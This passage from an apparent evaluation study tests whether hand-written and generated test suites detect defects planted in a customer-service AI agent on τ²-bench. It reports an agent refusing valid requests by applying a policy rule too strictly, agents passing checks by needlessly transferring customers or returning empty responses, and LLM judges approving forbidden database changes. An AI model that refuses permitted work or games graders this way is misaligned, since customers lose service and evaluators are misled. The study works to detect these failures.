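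Yadav then made seven faulty copies of the agent and ran both suites once on the original and once on each copy. Yadav counted a defect as detected if the pass rate dropped by more than 0.10 and the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. The table gives the drops, and a negative number means the faulty copy passed more tests than the original.

| Planted defect | Hand-written suite | Generated suite |
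|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule on cancelling within 24 hours | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Reverse one policy condition ("cannot" becomes "can") | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Remove the tool that cancels reservations | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Rename one parameter of a tool | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Always transfer the customer to a human | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Keep only the first 40% of the policy | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Keep only the last four turns of the conversation | −0.08 | −0.04 |

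The generated suite detected one of the seven defects, the forced transfer to a human. The hand-written suite detected none, because the intervals for its two largest drops included zero. The generated suite may have detected more because it is larger, since random subsets of 50 generated tests did not detect any defect in a majority of 20 draws. The count also depends on the threshold. The renamed parameter reduced the number of passing tests in the generated suite by nine out of 90, and a drop of ten would have counted as a second detection. With a threshold of 0.15, neither suite would have detected any defect.

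### How far one defect can lower the pass rate

Record each test as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For a suite of N tests, the drop in the pass rate is

drop = (1/N) · [sum of (before − after) over the affected tests + sum of (before − after) over the other tests].

An affected test can add at most 1 to the first sum, and only if it passed before the change. If b of the affected tests passed, the defect's own contribution to the drop is therefore at most

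ceiling = b/N.

A tester can calculate this before any defect exists, using one run of the original agent and a list of the tests that depend on a given rule or tool.

For example, seven hand-written tasks required the missing cancellation tool, and the original agent passed three of them. The defect could make only those three passes fail, so the ceiling on its effect was 3/50 = 0.06, below the threshold of 0.10.

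| Tasks | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 that require the tool | 3 | 0 |
| 43 others | 22 | 27 |
| All 50 | 25 | 27 |

The defect reached its ceiling, yet the total number of passes rose by two because five more of the unaffected tasks happened to pass. On the retail part of the benchmark, Yadav removed a tool for exchanging items. Six tasks that had passed then failed, but the total still rose from 20 to 21 out of 48. The ceiling there was 6/48 = 0.125, so a ceiling above the threshold does not guarantee detection.

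Changes of this size are normal for single runs. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran the same 50 airline tasks twice with an older model, once with the standard agent and once inside a wrapper with all its functions switched off. Seven tasks passed only in the first run and seven others only in the second. If 14 results change in random directions, the typical net change is √14, or nearly four tasks. That moves the pass rate by about 0.075, which is more than the missing tool's maximum effect. Averaging seven runs of each version would reduce the noise to about 0.03. The extra runs would have been cheap, since all 1,120 airline conversations in Yadav's experiment cost $3.17.

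Yadav could list the affected tests for five of the seven defects. Four of these defects had a ceiling of 0.10 or less on both suites. The fifth, the shortened policy, had a ceiling of 0.49 on the generated suite, but removing 60% of the text lowered the pass rate there by only 0.02. The ceiling can therefore rule out detection but can't predict it. With a threshold of 0.05, only the deleted rule would have had a ceiling too low for detection on both suites, but the suites would still have missed the reversed condition and the missing tool because of noise.

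Generating more tests with the same mix does not raise the ceiling. If 16 of 180 tests pass and depend on the tool, the ceiling is 16/180, the same as for 8 of 90 tests.

### Scoring the affected cells

The grid records which requirement each test is about, so a tester can calculate the pass rate over only the n affected tests. The largest possible drop then becomes b/n. For the missing cancellation tool, this maximum rises from 3/50 = 0.06 to 3/7 = 0.43 on the hand-written suite, and from 8/90 = 0.09 to 8/12 = 0.67 on the generated one. The measured drops equalled these maximums, and their intervals excluded zero. The missing exchange tool also caused a clear drop of 0.43 in the 14 retail tasks that required it.

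Yadav later reran the seven hand-written airline tasks three times. The agent without the tool failed all 21 trials, which confirms that it was broken. The original agent passed only three, all on the same task, so two of its three earlier passes had been lucky. The drop in pass rate therefore shrank from 0.43 to 0.14. The value of b in the ceiling is unreliable for the same reason. With about one expected pass instead of three, the whole-suite ceiling would be 0.02.

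Scoring by cell still did not detect the reversed condition, one of the two changes to the policy. The other change, deleting the cancellation rule, raised the pass rate by 0.31 on the 13 hand-written tasks involving that rule, because the original agent had applied it too strictly and refused valid requests. An average over the whole suite combines such accidental improvements with real damage.

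The generator had not extracted the deleted rule as a requirement, so the grid had no cell for it. None of the 90 generated tests covered the rule, even though the grid was full. Full coverage of requirements means only that a suite covers the list it started from. Hand-written suites have gaps too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) used language models to compare tasks with the policy, and estimated that the 50 airline tasks in a later version of the benchmark challenge only 31% to 46% of the policy's items.

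The method also assumes that the tester knows what changed. This is reasonable when a developer has just edited a tool, but a model provider can update the underlying model without warning. A tester who then checks all 30 requirements for a drop, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for each, would get at least one false alarm 53% of the time. Three tests per requirement, each run once, are also too few for a reliable result, so checking every requirement takes repeated runs and a stricter criterion.

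### A defect in conduct

Removing a tool is a defect aligned with the descriptor, since the grid and the grading rules show which tests it affects. The forced transfer to a human is not aligned, because it changed what the agent did in conversations about many requirements, and no requirement or kind of scenario separates those conversations from the rest.

On the hand-written airline tasks, the share of conversations with a transfer rose from 36% to 84%, while the number of passes went from 25 to 26. Many of these tasks contain a request that the policy forbids, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that transfers every such customer to a human also leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had shown this weakness in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, where an agent that returned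 only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks.

The behaviour also occurs without a planted defect. *XYEval* (2026) gives an example from the same benchmark in which an agent correctly refuses to refund a completed flight, then transfers the customer to a human when the customer becomes aggressive.

On retail, the generator extracted no requirement about transfers, and none of the sampled hand-written tasks mentioned one, so the ceiling was zero. Yet the pass rate on the hand-written tasks dropped by 0.17, which counted as a detection. This does not contradict the formula, which limits a defect's effect only on the tests that the tester has listed as affected, so a ceiling of zero provides no assurance when the list is incomplete. Scoring by cell did not help on the generated airline suite. Only nine of its 90 tests mentioned a transfer, and they showed a drop of 0.11 whose interval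 included zero, so the whole suite gave better evidence.

Detection also depended on the grader. On the generated suites, the database checks recorded drops of 0.07 for airline and zero for retail, while the language model that read the transcripts recorded drops of 0.22 and 0.20. But Im found that such judges can miss forbidden database changes. Of 11 airline and retail conversations in which the agent made a database change that the policy forbade, a judge based on a small model approved at least ten, and a stronger model approved six.

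The kind of scenario made some difference. A suite of the 30 routine requests detected none of the seven defects, although it covered every requirement. Suites of 30 tests drawn from all three kinds of scenario detected the forced transfer in 5 of 20 draws, despite covering only about 21 requirements on average. Yadav suggests that edge cases and adversarial requests are more likely to lead to a transfer. The corresponding experiment with personas was inconclusive because suites with more personas also contained more tests.

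### How much the pilot supports

The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any suite scored by its average, but the detection counts come from one benchmark family and one model. That model served as the agent, the customer and the judge, so all three may share blind spots. Yadav planted each kind of defect once in the airline agent and ran each test once per version. Only two kinds were repeated on retail, after Yadav had seen the airline results. The margin of error on the hand-written suite was about 0.15, which is larger than the threshold.

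Yadav fixed the threshold and the main score in advance, but chose the scores for affected cells, the comparison of graders and the experiments with suite composition after seeing the main results. The findings from these later analyses are better treated as hypotheses for a larger study. The most secure of them is that scoring by cell exposes a missing tool, because this result appeared in both domains and the affected tasks are impossible without the tool.

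### Descriptors from the agent's tool calls

Yadav proposed two ways to assign defects of conduct to cells, but tested neither. The first uses hand-designed behaviour descriptors that describe the run instead of the specification. A program reads each conversation log and records, as yes-or-no properties, which tools the agent called, whether it changed any data, and whether it ended by making a change, refusing or transferring the customer.

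With such a descriptor, a forced transfer can affect only the tests in which the original agent made no transfer, which are 32 of the 50 hand-written airline tasks. Even if all 18 conversations with a transfer had passed, at least seven of the 25 passes must have come from these 32, so the ceiling is at least 7/50 = 0.14. That is above the threshold, but the database checks would still accept many needless transfers. Counting the conversations in each cell avoids this problem. Conversations with a transfer rose from 18 to 42 of the 50, an increase of 48 percentage points, while the pass rate changed by only two points.

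*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists 14 tools for the airline agent. Recording whether the agent used each tool gives 14 yes-or-no properties, and crossing them would create 2^14 = 16,384 cells, far more than 90 tests could fill. Treating each property separately, as Yadav proposes, needs only 28 cells but does not record which tools the agent used together.

Evidence from other systems suggests that logs reveal many changes, but not all. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults in ten systems whose agents pass requests to each other. They ran tests three times and compared the tool calls, attempted forbidden calls and hand-overs in the logs. Deleting an agent's instructions changed these records in 36 of 47 cases, even though the map of agents, tools and permissions stayed the same. Making a tool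 return errors or malformed data changed them in only 45 of 80, because an agent can call a broken tool in the usual way.

A descriptor also needs tests that reach its cells. A small suite modelled on ordinary task benchmarks detected 56% of the faults that could change the logs, and about half of the faults that let an agent make a forbidden call. A suite with a test for every agent, permitted call, forbidden call and hand-over detected all of them, but this was guaranteed because Kahani and Bagherzadeh used that suite to decide which faults were detectable.

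Im compared just two facts from the log, whether a task required a database change and whether the agent made one, and caught all 11 forbidden changes. The check would still miss a needless transfer on a task that requires no change, because it would classify the result as a correct refusal.

### Clusters learned from action sequences

Yadav's second proposal is a learned descriptor for defects that no single action reveals. A clustering algorithm groups the original agent's runs by their sequence of tool calls, and each group becomes a cell. After a change to the agent, the tester checks whether the share of runs in any group has shifted, which requires no grading.

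The closest evidence comes from *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), which embedded each action and the response to it, clustered these steps, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the cluster labels whether a run would succeed. On τ²-bench, the classifier scored a successful run higher than a failed one 86% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. Ignoring the order of the steps worked about as well as using sequences of two and better than using sequences of five, so a tester might start with counts of actions. However, the classifier learned from about 33 labelled runs per task, and the study used only tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and planted no defects.

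Clusters of full transcripts can also reflect a run's outcome or project instead of the agent's behaviour. To avoid this, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, removed phrases such as "tests passed" and repository-specific names before embedding the runs of coding agents. Their method then estimates the overall pass rate from only the most typical runs, which suits that purpose but would tend to leave out the unusual cells where a defect may appear.

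A shift between groups shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether it has become worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) summarised each run in 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, and reported detecting behavioural changes 86% of the time while the pass rate stayed at 100%. The experiment contained no planted defects, so it does not show how many of those changes a developer would have wanted flagged. A tester would still have to grade a sample of runs from the groups that grew or shrank.

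Clusters fitted to the original agent may, like TopoMap's groups, include a new kind of behaviour without marking it as new. For a plot of one retail task, Gill and colleagues used a clustering algorithm that marks steps as noise if they don't resemble any group. An increase in these steps after a change to the agent would be worth checking first.
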